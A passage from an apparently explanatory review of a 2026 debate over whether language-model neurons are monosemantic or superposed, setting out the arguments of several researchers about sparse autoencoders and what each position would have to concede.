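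Other replies accept much of the evidence but argue that less follows from it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the running total that all blocks add to) but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, clean neurons and superposed features can exist in the same model, and the many SAEs trained on the residual stream still have superposed features to separate. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the choice of test text is critical.

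Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also support Goodfire, but they look at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

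According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### What each position would have to concede

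The evidence hardest for Goodfire to explain comes from InceptionV1, the network it favours. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. If the network uses those detectors, some of its units are combinations of neurons. The small model of Korznikov and colleagues is also hard for Goodfire to explain, because compressing its sparse layer into a dense one produced superposition. If the audits hold, though, defenders of SAEs would have to accept that polysemantic neurons were a weaker reason for training SAEs than almost everyone assumed.

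Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of what the model uses. The low overlap between their runs supports them against claims that an SAE has found all of a model's features, or that the model lacks a feature because the SAE didn't find it. But some latents recurred in nearly every run, which is hard to explain if all decompositions are equally arbitrary, so they would have to accept that the data and the loss determine part of the dictionary.

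Song and colleagues argue that researchers should demand agreement between runs, and that good training can achieve it. Their results support this for common latents in a small model, but rare latents and much larger SAEs don't yet meet the standard. Agreement between runs also wouldn't establish that the atoms are right, as PCA shows.

Peng and colleagues take the boldest position, that there is one true set of atoms and that SAEs recover the common ones first. Their claim is also the easiest to test. If SAEs trained on token-by-token activations kept learning mixtures of common features as both width and k grew, Peng and colleagues would have to give up the claim for those activations. The claim is already hard to reconcile with the noun latents that switched off when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives, since a fixed atom for "shovel" should still be present when the shovel is yellow.
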